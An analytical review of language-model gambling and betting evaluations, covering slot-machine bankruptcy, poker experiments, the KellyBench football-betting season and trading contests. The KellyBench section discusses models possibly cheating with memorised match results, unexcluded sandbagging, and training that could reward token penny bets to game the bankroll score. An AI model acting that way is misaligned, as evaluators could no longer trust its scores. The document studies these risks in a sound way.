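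Lee and colleagues tested whether models imitate a betting style by putting a worked example of a game in the prompt. The player in the example either bet cautiously or raised the stakes. They compared the two versions for three models under fixed and free betting, and found a clear difference in only one of the six comparisons. In that one, Gemini with free bets went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one. LLaMA, which gambled most heavily, went bankrupt in about 82% of games with free bets after either example.

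They conclude that imitation explains little of the gap between fixed and free bets. But the test only shows that most of the models didn't copy one player in the prompt. A model that had already learned gambling habits from its training text could behave the same way after both examples. The Gemini result is also doubtful, because both examples overstated the balance after a win by one stake. The escalating player won a larger bet, so the error made escalation look more profitable.

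Other experiments show that models can copy human choices from a description. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that two currencies had equal value but that people preferred one of them. The models favoured sure payments in the popular currency, though less strongly when this cost them more.

The researchers also gave the models research summaries on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Models that read about stronger loss aversion showed more of it, even though the text described it as a bias. This second result is weaker evidence of imitation, because the researchers told the models in the prompt to use only the information provided.

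*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with each coin flip until the game ends. The average prize is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play. Most of the models also made low bids, but the study found that such bids can arise without human-like reasoning.

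A better test of whether LLaMA is imitating gambling stories would present the same choices, with the same odds, as unnamed numerical options without the casino setting. If LLaMA still went bankrupt just as often, imitation would be an unlikely cause.

### Signals of risk-taking inside the models

The weights of LLaMA and Gemma are public, so Lee and colleagues could examine what these models compute just before they bet. They trained a simple statistical model to predict from this internal state what share of its balance each model would stake, after removing the effects of the current balance and the round number. On the slot machine, the predictions accounted for about 17% of the remaining variation for Gemma and 11% for LLaMA. The internal state therefore carries some information about the coming bet, but too little for reliable warnings.

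The researchers also averaged each model's internal state over unusually bold rounds and subtracted the average over unusually cautious ones. The difference is a direction, a pattern of changes they could add to the model's computations or remove from them. Adding it made both models bet more than adding random patterns of the same size did. Removing it cut Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%.

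When Lee and colleagues added the pattern that best predicted the bets, the bets did not change. A signal that helps monitor risk-taking may therefore not help control it. The direction that did change the bets carried over only partly to other games. On Gemma, seven of ten planned tests came out as predicted, but the pass mark set in advance was eight.

Earlier work on the same Gemma model supports the idea that risk-taking has a partly separate internal basis. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles and used these to find a direction in its activations related to its preferences. Adding the direction made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model choose them less often.

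With open models, an evaluator could use this method to check how much a score depends on risk attitude by running the same test twice, once adding the direction and once subtracting it. The evaluator would also have to check that neither change affected the model's knowledge.

### Newer models

All six of Lee and colleagues' models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and there is reason to doubt that newer models would bet the same way. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on simple risky choices. Models trained to reason chose much as a risk-neutral agent would, and wording the choices as gains or losses barely affected them. Conversational models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, were less consistent. Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to be the main difference between the groups.

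Ge and colleagues also found that conversational models made less risk-neutral choices when they were given a list of past results instead of the odds. Slot-machine logs and the records of earlier rounds in many bankroll tests are lists of this kind.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested some of the leading models of 2026. GPT-4.1 was willing to trade a gamble worth 10 tokens on average for a guaranteed 7.57 tokens. For GPT-5.6, the figure was 9.49, which counts as perfect risk neutrality under their method. A risk-neutral model should refuse to play Lee and colleagues' slot machine, because every bet loses money on average.

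GPT-5.6 Sol also treated payoffs mostly as plain numbers, whether they were money, tokens or other goods. This is evidence against the model imitating people, who do not treat every kind of prize alike. Claude Opus 5 was an exception to the trend because it was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context. Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. A model that refuses to gamble would do perfectly on a slot machine that loses money on average, but a test of betting skill could not measure its ability.

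These were single choices, so they don't show what the models would do after a run of losses. Different measures of risk attitude can also disagree. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), Opus 5 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on a risk-taking questionnaire (3.08 versus 2.06). Yet Opus 5 was the cautious model in Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt in almost half of its slot-machine games with free bets.

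The trend across OpenAI's models may also continue past neutrality. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that successive versions took more risks in a gambling task and came to give losses less weight than equal gains.

Some recent agents stake everything when they can. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) gave agents a virtual $10 to stake on financial forecasting models they had built. Of 16 Claude Opus 5.5 agents free to choose their stakes, 11 staked their whole balance in every round. This was not reckless, because their forecasts made money on average and a bad round cost only part of the stake.

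Eight of the 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents never staked anything, at least partly because some stopped before the betting began. An evaluator who saw only their unchanged balances might think they had chosen to preserve their bankrolls. Opus 5.5 agents earned 18.1 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol agents on average, but Bencsik and colleagues attribute only 0.6 points of that to staking decisions. Most of the rest came from better forecasting models.

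*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) looked directly for loss-chasing. Its trading agents neither took more risk nor traded more often after losses. But the agents worked under explicit trading rules, so the result may be due more to the rules than to the models.

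## Poker experiments on stakes and stack size

In poker, a bet's result also depends on how other players respond to it, unlike on a slot machine. The experiments in this section use no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages, with betting before and after each stage. Two players make forced bets, called the small blind and the big blind, at the start of each hand. A player can then fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise (bet more). A player's chips are its stack, and in a no-limit game it can bet all of them at any time. If everyone else folds, the remaining player wins the pot, whatever its cards.

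### Cautious and bold players

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues had six models play six-player poker, with 1,000 chips each and blinds of 5 and 10. Each model played 30 blocks of 100 hands against copies of itself and another 30 blocks against the other five models.

The researchers measured how often a model chose to enter a hand before any shared cards appeared, not counting forced blinds, and how often it raised at that stage. Against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most cautious, was one of three models that entered roughly 18% to 23% of hands and raised in 6% to 15%.

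| Model | Hands won against copies | Hands won in mixed play | Average gain on a winning hand in mixed play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 8.1% | 163 chips |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 17.0% | 12.1% | 100 chips |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.9% | 12.9% | 125 chips |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.2% | 18.7% | 147 chips |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.8% | 19.2% | 168 chips |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.2% | 30.8% | 130 chips |

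The results against copies can't rank the models, because six identical players each win about a sixth of the hands however well they play. In mixed play, the share of hands won ranged from 8% for Gemini to 31% for GPT-5.4.

Part of this spread comes from the rivals. Qwen and DeepSeek did not play significantly differently in mixed play, yet they won fewer hands. GPT-5.4 had more chances to win uncontested because cautious rivals often fold. Two remaining players who each enter 20% of hands will both fold about 64% of the time, compared with about 30% if each enters 45%. GPT-5.4's average gain on a winning hand fell from 413 chips against copies of itself to 130 in mixed play, which fits a shift towards many small, uncontested pots.

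The rivals differed in skill as well as in caution, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the spread is due to risk attitude. A better test would seat the same model with five cautious players and then with five bold ones of similar skill.

The share of hands won is also a poor measure of success, because a model can increase it just by folding less. In mixed play, the models won between 45% and 58% of the hands they entered, a much narrower range than for all hands.

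Rong and colleagues don't report how much the models lost in the hands they didn't win. When a model plays copies of itself, gains and losses must balance, so GPT-5.4 must have lost an average of about 86 chips in each of those hands, compared with about 6 for Gemini. In mixed play, GPT-5.4 may have won the most hands and still lost chips overall, which would have happened if its average loss was more than about 58 chips.

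In *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), seven models played 50 sessions of 20 hands, each starting every session with 1,000 chips. GPT-5.4 won 18% of the hands, more than an equal share of 14%, but lost 1,060 chips in total. Claude Opus 4.6 won only slightly more hands, 19.4%, but gained 15,730 chips.

Styles of play changed less between the two experiments than results did. Gemini 3.1 Pro was again the most cautious, entering 14.8% of hands, and GPT-5.4 again entered the most, at 32%. The experiments used different prompts and mostly different opponents, so these styles probably aren't specific to one set-up.

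### Higher blinds and shorter stacks

Rong and colleagues also tested whether models play differently when more is at stake. In one experiment, they raised the big blind from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200 but kept every player's starting stack at 1,000 chips, so the stack fell from 100 big blinds to five. Each model played 30 blocks against copies of itself at each blind level.

Five of the six models entered fewer hands and raised less often as the blinds rose. The table shows the average change per level, in percentage points.

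| Model | Hands entered | Hands raised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Over the three steps, Claude's entry rate fell by about 14 points, while Gemini's hardly changed. GPT-5.4 cut back more on raising than on entering.

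In the other experiment, the blinds stayed at 5 and 10, but one player's stack was cut to 500 or 100 chips. Most models entered fewer hands when short of chips, and Xiaomi's model cut back the most. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less with 100 chips, and Gemini again barely changed its play.

These short-stack results are less certain because each condition had only ten runs. If each run was a block of 100 hands, an entry rate near 25% would have a margin of error of almost three points. Chance could explain a mild drop like Qwen's but is unlikely to explain a large one like Xiaomi's. The paper reports no significance tests for either experiment.

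### Caution or correct play?

Rong and colleagues read the changes as adaptation to risk, but a risk-neutral player should also change its play when its stack shrinks.

Suppose a model holds a pair of twos, a rival raises to 30 chips, and everyone else folds. The model has about a 12% chance of finding another two among the first three shared cards. If it calls and gives up whenever it misses, it needs to gain about 225 chips on average each time it hits to break even. If both players have 100 chips, it can gain at most 115 (the rival's 100 plus 15 in blinds), so it should fold. If both have 1,000, calling might gain chips on average. A model that calls with the large stack and folds with the small one could therefore simply be playing well.

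Higher blinds can also favour bold play. With blinds of 100 and 200, each hand starts with 300 chips in the pot, or 30% of a starting stack, so a raise that makes everyone fold wins far more than at the lowest blind level. GPT-5.4 still enters hands but raises less, which is therefore harder to explain as skill.

Gemini's steady entry rate is similarly ambiguous. We can't tell from that rate alone whether Gemini followed a fixed habit regardless of its stack or changed which hands it played while entering about as many.

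A comparison with near-perfect play would help. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a poker program, GTO Wizard AI, that approximates a strategy no opponent can exploit, at any stack size. If Claude folded more hands than the program at five big blinds but not at 100, excessive caution with a short stack would explain this better than skill.

The instructions are another problem. Rong and colleagues told the models that this was a research task and "not a real-money decision". They didn't tell the models to win as many chips as possible, so a model could fold often without failing at a stated goal. They also told the models to account for the "effective stack", the most that a player can win from or lose to a given opponent. A model that became more careful with fewer chips may have been following that instruction.

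The short-stack test may also have changed how the rivals played, because they too saw a sign of a short stack. In one published hand, a player with 1,000 chips was given an effective stack figure of 100, apparently because one opponent had only 100, although the player could have bet far more against the others.

The published hands also suggest that stacks returned to their starting size after every hand. If so, a model that lost all its chips could play the next hand as usual, so it had no bankroll to protect. In that case, the experiment can't show whether a model would gamble to avoid ruin, as the nearly bankrupt company in the theory section had reason to do.

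*Poker Arena* comes closer to a bankroll test, because chips carried over within a session and the prompt told models to maximise their stacks over the long run. Singla and colleagues also measured how much models changed their style in the seven hands after a bad loss, on a scale where 1 means no change. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.89, and all seven models were within 0.024 of one another.

So there was little sign of the loss-chasing that some models showed on the slot machine. But the measure doesn't distinguish bolder play from more timid play, so it can't rule out a small tendency to chase losses. The blinds also rose every five hands, which could change how a model played even if it wasn't reacting to the loss.

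### How many hands a ranking needs

Luck makes short poker contests a weak guide to ability. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), models played 100 hands each against Slumbot, a strong poker program. GPT-5-mini won an average of 2.4 big blinds per hand and a small Qwen model with four billion parameters won 1.5, while the larger GPT-5 lost 0.7. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's win rate at about 5 big blinds per hundred hands, so GPT-5-mini's result, about 236 per hundred, must be mostly luck.

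In *Poker Arena*, Claude Opus 4.6 won overall but came first in only 14 of the 50 sessions. After all 1,000 hands, Singla and colleagues could distinguish only its gain and the loss of the last-placed model, Kimi K2, from breaking even. They call the middle of the ranking a statistical tie.

Somewhat longer contests can still be hard to interpret. OpenAI's o3 beat eight other models over 3,799 hands, according to tbreak's *openai o3 wins ai poker tournament*. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* credits o3's consistent play, but good cards could also explain a win in a contest of that length.

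The clearest warning comes from Provost and colleagues, who had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. They report both the actual winnings and an estimate that statistically removes much of the luck:

| Model | Actual result per 100 hands | Result adjusted for luck |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (extra high reasoning) | +29.1 big blinds | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 |
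| GPT-5.3 (extra high reasoning) | −26.3 | −16.0 |

Judged by chips won, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to beat a far stronger program. GPT-5.3, which had the best adjusted result, came sixth by chips won. Even the adjusted results don't settle the order of the top four models, because the differences between them are small compared with the remaining uncertainty.

Without a correction for luck, a reliable ranking could take hundreds of thousands of hands. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands over 150,000 hands, with an uncertainty of 4.1 either way. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so after 5,000 hands it would have been about 22, which is larger than the winning margin. Even 4.1 is nearly as large as a strong professional's usual win rate.

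*PokerSkill* (2026) puts the cost of GPT-5.5 at about $0.30 a hand, so 5,000 hands would cost about $1,500 and 150,000 would cost about $45,000.

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) spread its hands over many short games. It describes a single 100-hand game as "extremely noisy" because a model that finished first in one seating went out early in another. To set a baseline, ten models played 10,000 hands, using ten sets of shuffled cards with ten seating plans for each. Each new model then played at least 50 games. The full benchmark covers 17 models and 20,000 hands. Playing more hands can't remove a distortion that comes from the scoring.

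Vals AI ranks models by their chips and by the order in which they go broke. Stacks carry over, and a model that loses everything is out of that game. A model that folds every hand in one of these ten-player games pays 1.5 big blinds in forced bets every ten hands, so it finishes 100 hands with about 85 of its original 100 big blinds. It therefore ranks above every rival that went broke, without having shown any skill.

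The payout rule may therefore have helped Gemini 3 Flash, which came third with a cautious style. But GPT-5.2 came first while playing relatively many hands, so a high place didn't require caution. In Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues' *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, models wrote poker-playing programs. The top models' programs tended to be balanced or aggressive, while lower-ranked models' programs were more defensive. The best style seems to vary with the scoring and the opponents.

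Other contests treat going broke differently. *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) let models buy new chips during two-player matches. They did so 368 times in 15,000 hands, about once every 41 hands, so going broke was common but did not end the match. Google's Game Arena poker tournament in February 2026 was a knockout, with eight models competing in two-player matches. One unlucky match can eliminate a strong model from a knockout, while a league would give it more chances to recover.

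When every model plays the same fixed opponent, a model's score does not depend on which other models enter. Each model in Provost and colleagues' benchmark played the same program, with stacks reset after every hand, and the prompt told the model to maximise its expected value. Risk-taking still affected the scores. A simple program that always went all-in lost 381 big blinds per hundred hands, while one that folded at every opportunity lost only 65. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning lost 108, so it would have done better by always folding when it could.

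The fixed opponent, GTO Wizard AI, also doesn't adjust to the player it faces, so it doesn't learn to exploit that player's habits. GPT-5.3, for example, often called before the shared cards appeared but re-raised only with its best hands. An opponent that adjusts could learn to fold to those re-raises, and GPT-5.3 might score lower against it.

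## A season of football betting: KellyBench and other betting and trading benchmarks

KellyBench gives a model a single bankroll for a whole season of football betting, unlike a poker benchmark that resets the stacks after every hand. Grady and colleagues at the London start-up General Reasoning released KellyBench in April 2026.

KellyBench replays the 2023–24 English Premier League season over 120 matchdays. On each matchday, the model receives the fixtures and the bookmakers' final odds. It can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, or on whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It then receives the results. It also has match records going back to 1993 and detailed player statistics, and it can write programs that use this data to forecast results. The model starts with £220 and is told to maximise the long-term growth of its bankroll.

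Five models played the season five times each, and all of them lost money on average.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending in ruin | Forecast error compared with the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | +0.068 |
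| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | +0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. Current models might do better, because developers have since released stronger ones and the Claude Opus 5.5 agents in Bencsik and colleagues' experiment made money on average from their own financial forecasts.

The last column measures forecasting without regard to stakes. It gives the average log loss of the model's forecasts (the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better) minus that of the odds, on the bets the model placed. All five models forecast worse than the bookmakers. Apart from the tie at the top, the models rank in the same order on this measure as on returns, which is some evidence that the bankroll measures forecasting. The comparison is imperfect because each model chose its own bets, so the models were scored on different sets of bets.

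The size of the losses depended heavily on how much the models staked. At fair odds, a bettor who stakes the full Kelly amount loses growth in proportion to this forecast error. With GPT-5.4's forecasts, such a bettor would have lost about 84% of the bankroll over 115 bets, the model's average per run. Over Opus 4.6's 202 bets, the loss would have been about 96%. The two models lost 8% and 11% because they staked far less.

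### A penny a matchday

Grady and colleagues require a bet on every matchday so that models work on their forecasts instead of sitting out the season, but a one-penny bet meets the requirement.

One GPT-5.4 run took this option. It made roughly 160 tool calls to build and test a forecasting program before placing its first bet. The program's log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the 0.971 for the bookmakers' final odds. The model concluded it couldn't beat the market and bet £0.01 on 60% of the matchdays.

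A model could have bet a penny on every matchday from the start without opening a data file or knowing anything about football. It would have lost at most £1.20, or about 0.5% of its bankroll, and finished ahead of every model's average in the table. It would also have beaten at least 21 of the 25 individual runs. The exceptions are the three profitable runs and possibly an Opus run that lost 0.3%.

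GPT-5.4 showed good judgement in its run by making penny bets, since it had found no advantage to bet on. Other models lacked this judgement. In one run, GLM-5 noted on the first day that its program was barely more accurate than a simple baseline, but it kept betting and lost 62% of its bankroll.

The final balance can't show whether a model has such judgement, though, because a model that never makes a forecast can also bet pennies and finish with about £219. One Kimi run repeatedly declared the season over when it wasn't, then placed bets of a tenth of a penny as placeholders when it resumed.

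A model that fails to bet through incompetence can look even better. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reported that the first version of KellyBench covered eight systems. One of them, Arcee Trinity, placed no bets in two of its three runs because it failed to find the betting tools or use them correctly. The season can't advance without a bet, so Trinity's £220 would have stayed untouched, which is better than any average in the table. Grady and colleagues sensibly left Trinity and two other models out of their main results, but they had to look at more than the balance to do so.

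A larger compulsory bet would not fully solve the problem. If the rules required betting at least 1% of the bankroll on each matchday, a bettor with no skill who bet only the minimum would lose an average of about 6% over the season to the bookmakers' margin, and would still finish ahead of all five models.

The incentive to bet very little could matter more in training than in testing. KellyBench includes three earlier seasons for training models, with bankroll growth as the reward. A model that forecasts slightly worse than the bookmakers can raise its reward immediately by making tiny bets, whereas learning to beat them is hard and may take a long time. Training might therefore teach the model to preserve its bankroll first, and the resulting rise from −8% to about zero would look like better forecasting on a chart of returns.

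### Reckless bets and broken code

At the other extreme, six runs lost everything. Their logs show several different causes, although some of the runs look like reckless gambling.

In one Kimi run, the model wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount but never used it, because its tool commands kept coming out garbled. After about 50 failed commands, a malformed one staked £251 on Burnley against Luton. The model was ahead at that point, with about £256, so the bet took 98% of its bankroll, and the run ended in ruin. An evaluator who saw only the size of the bet would take it for extreme risk-seeking, although the model never decided to make it.

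Such gaps between plan and action were common. In seven of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for Kelly staking but never ran it when placing bets. In 13 runs it failed to use the betting tools correctly, and in eight it declared the task finished before the season ended. These weaknesses matter to anyone who wants to leave a model in charge of a long task, but they have little to do with forecasting or risk attitude.

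Large stakes can also come from bad forecasts. On the first matchday, Opus 4.6's program gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, while the odds implied 12.5%. A win would have made £7 profit per £1 staked, so the full Kelly stake on a 40.1% chance was about £69. Opus bet a quarter of that, £17, and another £11 on a draw and a low-scoring match. It lost all £28, nearly 13% of its bankroll.

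Opus was following a cautious staking rule, and the bet was large only because the forecast was so inaccurate. Opus then worked out that its program relied too much on how often home teams win overall. It rebuilt the program to give more weight to the bookmakers' odds, and recovered from a low of £135 to finish with £219.

A few decisions are harder to explain without some appetite for risk. In one run, Gemini loosened its rules to accept bets with an average loss, by its own estimate, of up to 10%, and went bankrupt. In another, Kimi overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on its final bet, although its instruction to maximise long-term growth called for the smaller Kelly stake.

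Grady and colleagues conclude that poor forecasting was the main cause of the losses and that poor risk management often made them worse. The forecast errors in the table support this, at least for the ranking of the models. Staking matters more for whether a model goes broke, since GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also forecast worse than the market but never went broke.

### How much was luck?

GPT-5.4's lead over Opus 4.6 may be due to a single bet. In its best run, GPT-5.4 staked 8% of its bankroll on each bet. It more than doubled its money, then lost ten bets in a row between March and April. With about £108 left, it staked £8.64 on the Arsenal v Aston Villa match at odds that returned ten times the stake. The bet won, and it finished the run up 34.1%.

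If that bet had lost and the later bets had gone the same way, the run would have finished with about £158, a loss of 28%. GPT-5.4's average return would then have been about −20%, well behind Opus.

Grady and colleagues compared the models' returns on individual matchdays and found no significant difference between the two leaders, GPT-5.4 and Opus (p = 0.209). GPT-5.4 led GLM-5 by 44 percentage points on average, but even that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). As they acknowledge, the evidence is probably weaker than these figures suggest, because all the runs cover the same matches. If underdogs won unusually often that season, every run that backed them would benefit.

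More runs would help compare the two models, but they would be expensive. Opus's five runs had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, and its average was only 3.3 points behind GPT-5.4's. If GPT-5.4's results vary as much, it would take roughly 440 runs of each model for a gap that small to reach twice its standard error. One run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000, so this would cost nearly $900,000 per model, and the result would still apply to only one season.

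Grady and colleagues also estimated how widely Opus's results could vary. They picked one of its five runs at random, drew matchday returns from that run to simulate a new season, and repeated this 50,000 times. About a third of the simulated seasons made a profit. An evaluator who ran Opus once could therefore easily conclude that it beats the bookmakers.

A profitable run isn't good evidence of a sound method either. Opus's best run relied on a program that had returned 9,858% when the model tested it on past seasons, because the program had already learned from those same matches. The model never updated the program during the season, and still finished 21.5% up. Grady and colleagues credit its small stakes. These did limit the damage from bad forecasts, but they can't make losing bets profitable on average, so the profit was probably luck.

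### Growth or average return

KellyBench rewards growth in the logarithm of the bankroll, but its main table shows the average return over five runs. A run that doubles its money and a run that loses everything average out to a return of zero. On a logarithmic scale, the loss outweighs any gain, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

If the models were ranked by the reward, GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi would tie for last place because each went bankrupt at least once. Opus's average log growth corresponds to a loss of about 14%, slightly more than its average loss of 11.2%. GPT-5.4 would still come first, with a loss between 10% and 13%.

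The choice also affects how Gemini compares with Kimi. Gemini's average return is 24 points better, but three of its five runs ended at zero and all its profit came from one of the other two. Kimi does better by the median, with a loss of about 89% against Gemini's 100%. Neither model showed much skill, but a reader of the main table would think Gemini was clearly the better bettor.

### Grading the method

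Because balances are so noisy, Grady and colleagues also graded each model's approach. After consulting people who had worked at leading quantitative betting funds, they drew up 45 criteria worth 52 points in total. For example, a model earns a point for treating newly promoted teams differently and up to two points for tracking how each team's strength changes over time.

| Model | Share of points | Average return |
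|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% | −11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | −7.9% |
| GLM-5 | 17.3% | −51.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.7% | −89.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | −66.0% |

Compared with the ranking by return, the two leaders swap places, and so do Gemini and Kimi. Across individual runs, grades correlated only moderately with returns. The GPT-5.4 run with the most elaborate strategy, which switched between four sets of betting rules based on their recent results, lost 32.9%.

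This kind of grading could distinguish careful penny bettors from idle ones. A model that bet pennies would earn points for building and testing a forecasting program, but very few if it bet without looking at the data.

The grading still favors a particular attitude to risk, however. A model gets no points for ignoring Kelly staking, one for betting the full Kelly amount and two for betting a fraction of it, so caution counts as sophistication. Betting a fraction may be sensible for a bettor with uncertain forecasts, but rewarding it partly creates the link between grades and survival. Runs with 11 to 18 points went bankrupt about 8% of the time, compared with about 55% of runs with five points or fewer, and Grady and colleagues say the staking criteria probably contribute to this difference.

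In three further runs, Opus received the criteria in advance. Its grade rose to 55% of the points and its average loss shrank to 0.7%. With so few runs, the improvement in returns could be chance. Even if it is real, Opus needed the experts' criteria to do about as well as a bettor who stakes only pennies.

### Human bettors

To test whether anyone could beat these odds with the data provided, Grady and colleagues gave two people a week each to try. One, who had two years' experience building football forecasting models, made 5.1%. The other, a deep-learning researcher new to sports betting, lost 4.3%. The Dixon-Coles model, a well-known statistical method from 1997, lost 15.4%, which was still better than three of the five language models.

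The experienced bettor also preserved the bankroll most of the time, placing only 39 bets in a season of 120 matchdays. This bettor designed about 260 possible inputs for the forecasts, kept fewer than ten after strict testing, and scored 73.1% on the experts' criteria. A low number of bets can therefore result from a lot of work.

Grady and colleagues conclude that models systematically underperform humans. The large difference in method fits that conclusion, but the difference in money is much weaker evidence because each person played only one season. The experienced bettor's own probabilities imply a 38% chance that those 39 bets would lose money overall.

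### Results that models may remember

All five models were trained on text written after the season ended, so they may have known some of the results. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley. It then wrote that it had to rely on its forecasting program, and it followed the program's recommendation.

The instructions told models to bet by fixed rules and warned that any model that didn't would lose its bankroll and be unable to bet. Grady and colleagues found no sign in the logs that any model disobeyed, but they worry that future models could cheat more subtly. The 2023–24 season had 3.28 goals per match, compared with a historical average of 2.67, so it had fewer draws than usual. A model that remembered this could leave out the usual adjustment for draws and bet against them, and the omission would look like an ordinary modelling choice.

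Grady and colleagues think this hasn't happened, mainly because the models did so badly. Poor results are reasonable evidence against successful cheating, but only if the models were trying to win. They accept that they can't completely rule out sandbagging, but consider it unlikely because developers train models to do well on tasks.

The threat also makes a good result hard to interpret. If two models remember the same scores and only one obeys the instruction to ignore them, the other will finish with more money, and its lead would measure willingness to break rules. Grady and colleagues advise other evaluators to read the logs and disqualify models that disobey, and they plan to move to live matches once models start doing well.

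### Tests on live markets

A live test avoids the problem of remembered results because the events haven't happened yet. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, in which models forecast events on real prediction markets. The models don't choose their stakes, so they can't make tiny bets, skip a market or go broke. Instead, the evaluators bet $1 in each market on whichever side looks cheaper relative to the model's forecast, and report the average return.

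Like a plain yes or no, though, the $1 bet doesn't show how confident the model was.

The rule also exposes a model's return to risks the model didn't choose. Suppose "yes" costs 5 cents and the model forecasts 6%. The evaluators spend the dollar on 20 "yes" contracts, which pay $20 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the prices match the true probabilities, this bet adds 19 times as much variance as a $1 bet at 50 cents. A handful of long shots could therefore decide which model has the best return. Prophet Arena also reports accuracy and calibration, which are less affected by this problem.

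The return from doing nothing is a less informative baseline in stock-trading tests than in football betting, because an investor with no skill can make money by holding shares while the market rises, whereas a bettor with no skill loses money on average. *StockBench* (2025) had agents trade large American stocks once a day for four months. The agents could make a profit but rarely beat simple baselines, so a profit alone was no sign of skill. *StockBench* leaves out trading costs, which makes frequent trading look better than it is, and warns that the short test period can affect the rankings.

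*LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran agents for 50 days on both stocks and prediction markets. Agents that did well in one market didn't reliably do well in the other. The paper concludes that each market requires different skills. Luck would produce the same pattern, since being lucky with stocks doesn't make a model more likely to be lucky on prediction markets. Repeating the test in the same market would help tell these explanations apart, because only skilled agents should reliably do well again.

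Alpha Arena shows how much a ranking can depend on the day the contest ends. Nof1, the lab that runs it, argues in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that models have memorised too much of the usual fixed tests, and that evaluators should instead test decisions in real, competitive settings. In the first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money.

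Partway through the Alpha Arena trading contest, DeepSeek led with a gain of 46% and GPT-5 had lost 75%, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reported that DeepSeek finished with $10,489 and GPT-5 with $4,126. In between, DeepSeek lost about 28% of its balance while GPT-5 gained about 65%. A contest covering only that period would have put GPT-5 far ahead of DeepSeek.

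Qwen3 Max won with $12,231. ForkLog quotes Nof1's founder as saying it pulled ahead "at the very end". Four of the six models lost money, but each model traded only one account for just over two weeks. That is too little evidence to call Qwen the best trader, or to conclude that language models can't trade crypto, as Protos does in the title of its article, *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

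The student project *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* describes a later season, which moved to American shares and gave models different instructions. One version stressed preserving capital and trading less. Another told each model its current rank and asked it to finish first. A third forced every trade to use borrowed money, at 10 or 20 times the model's own stake, so even a small fall in price could wipe out the stake. The first two versions come close to an experiment on risk-taking, because the market is the same and only the goal and the information about rivals differ. If a model traded much more boldly when asked to finish first, its balance in either version would depend partly on the instructions. Distinguishing that effect from luck would require several accounts per version.

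## A simulated business scored by its bank balance: Vending-Bench

A model that knew nothing about football could have beaten every model's average in KellyBench by betting pennies. Vending-Bench 2, from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, doesn't reward models for preserving their bankrolls in this way. Each model starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day to keep a vending machine in the city, so a model that never ordered any stock would run out of money after 250 days. Andon Labs ends the run early if a model misses the fee for more than ten days in a row.

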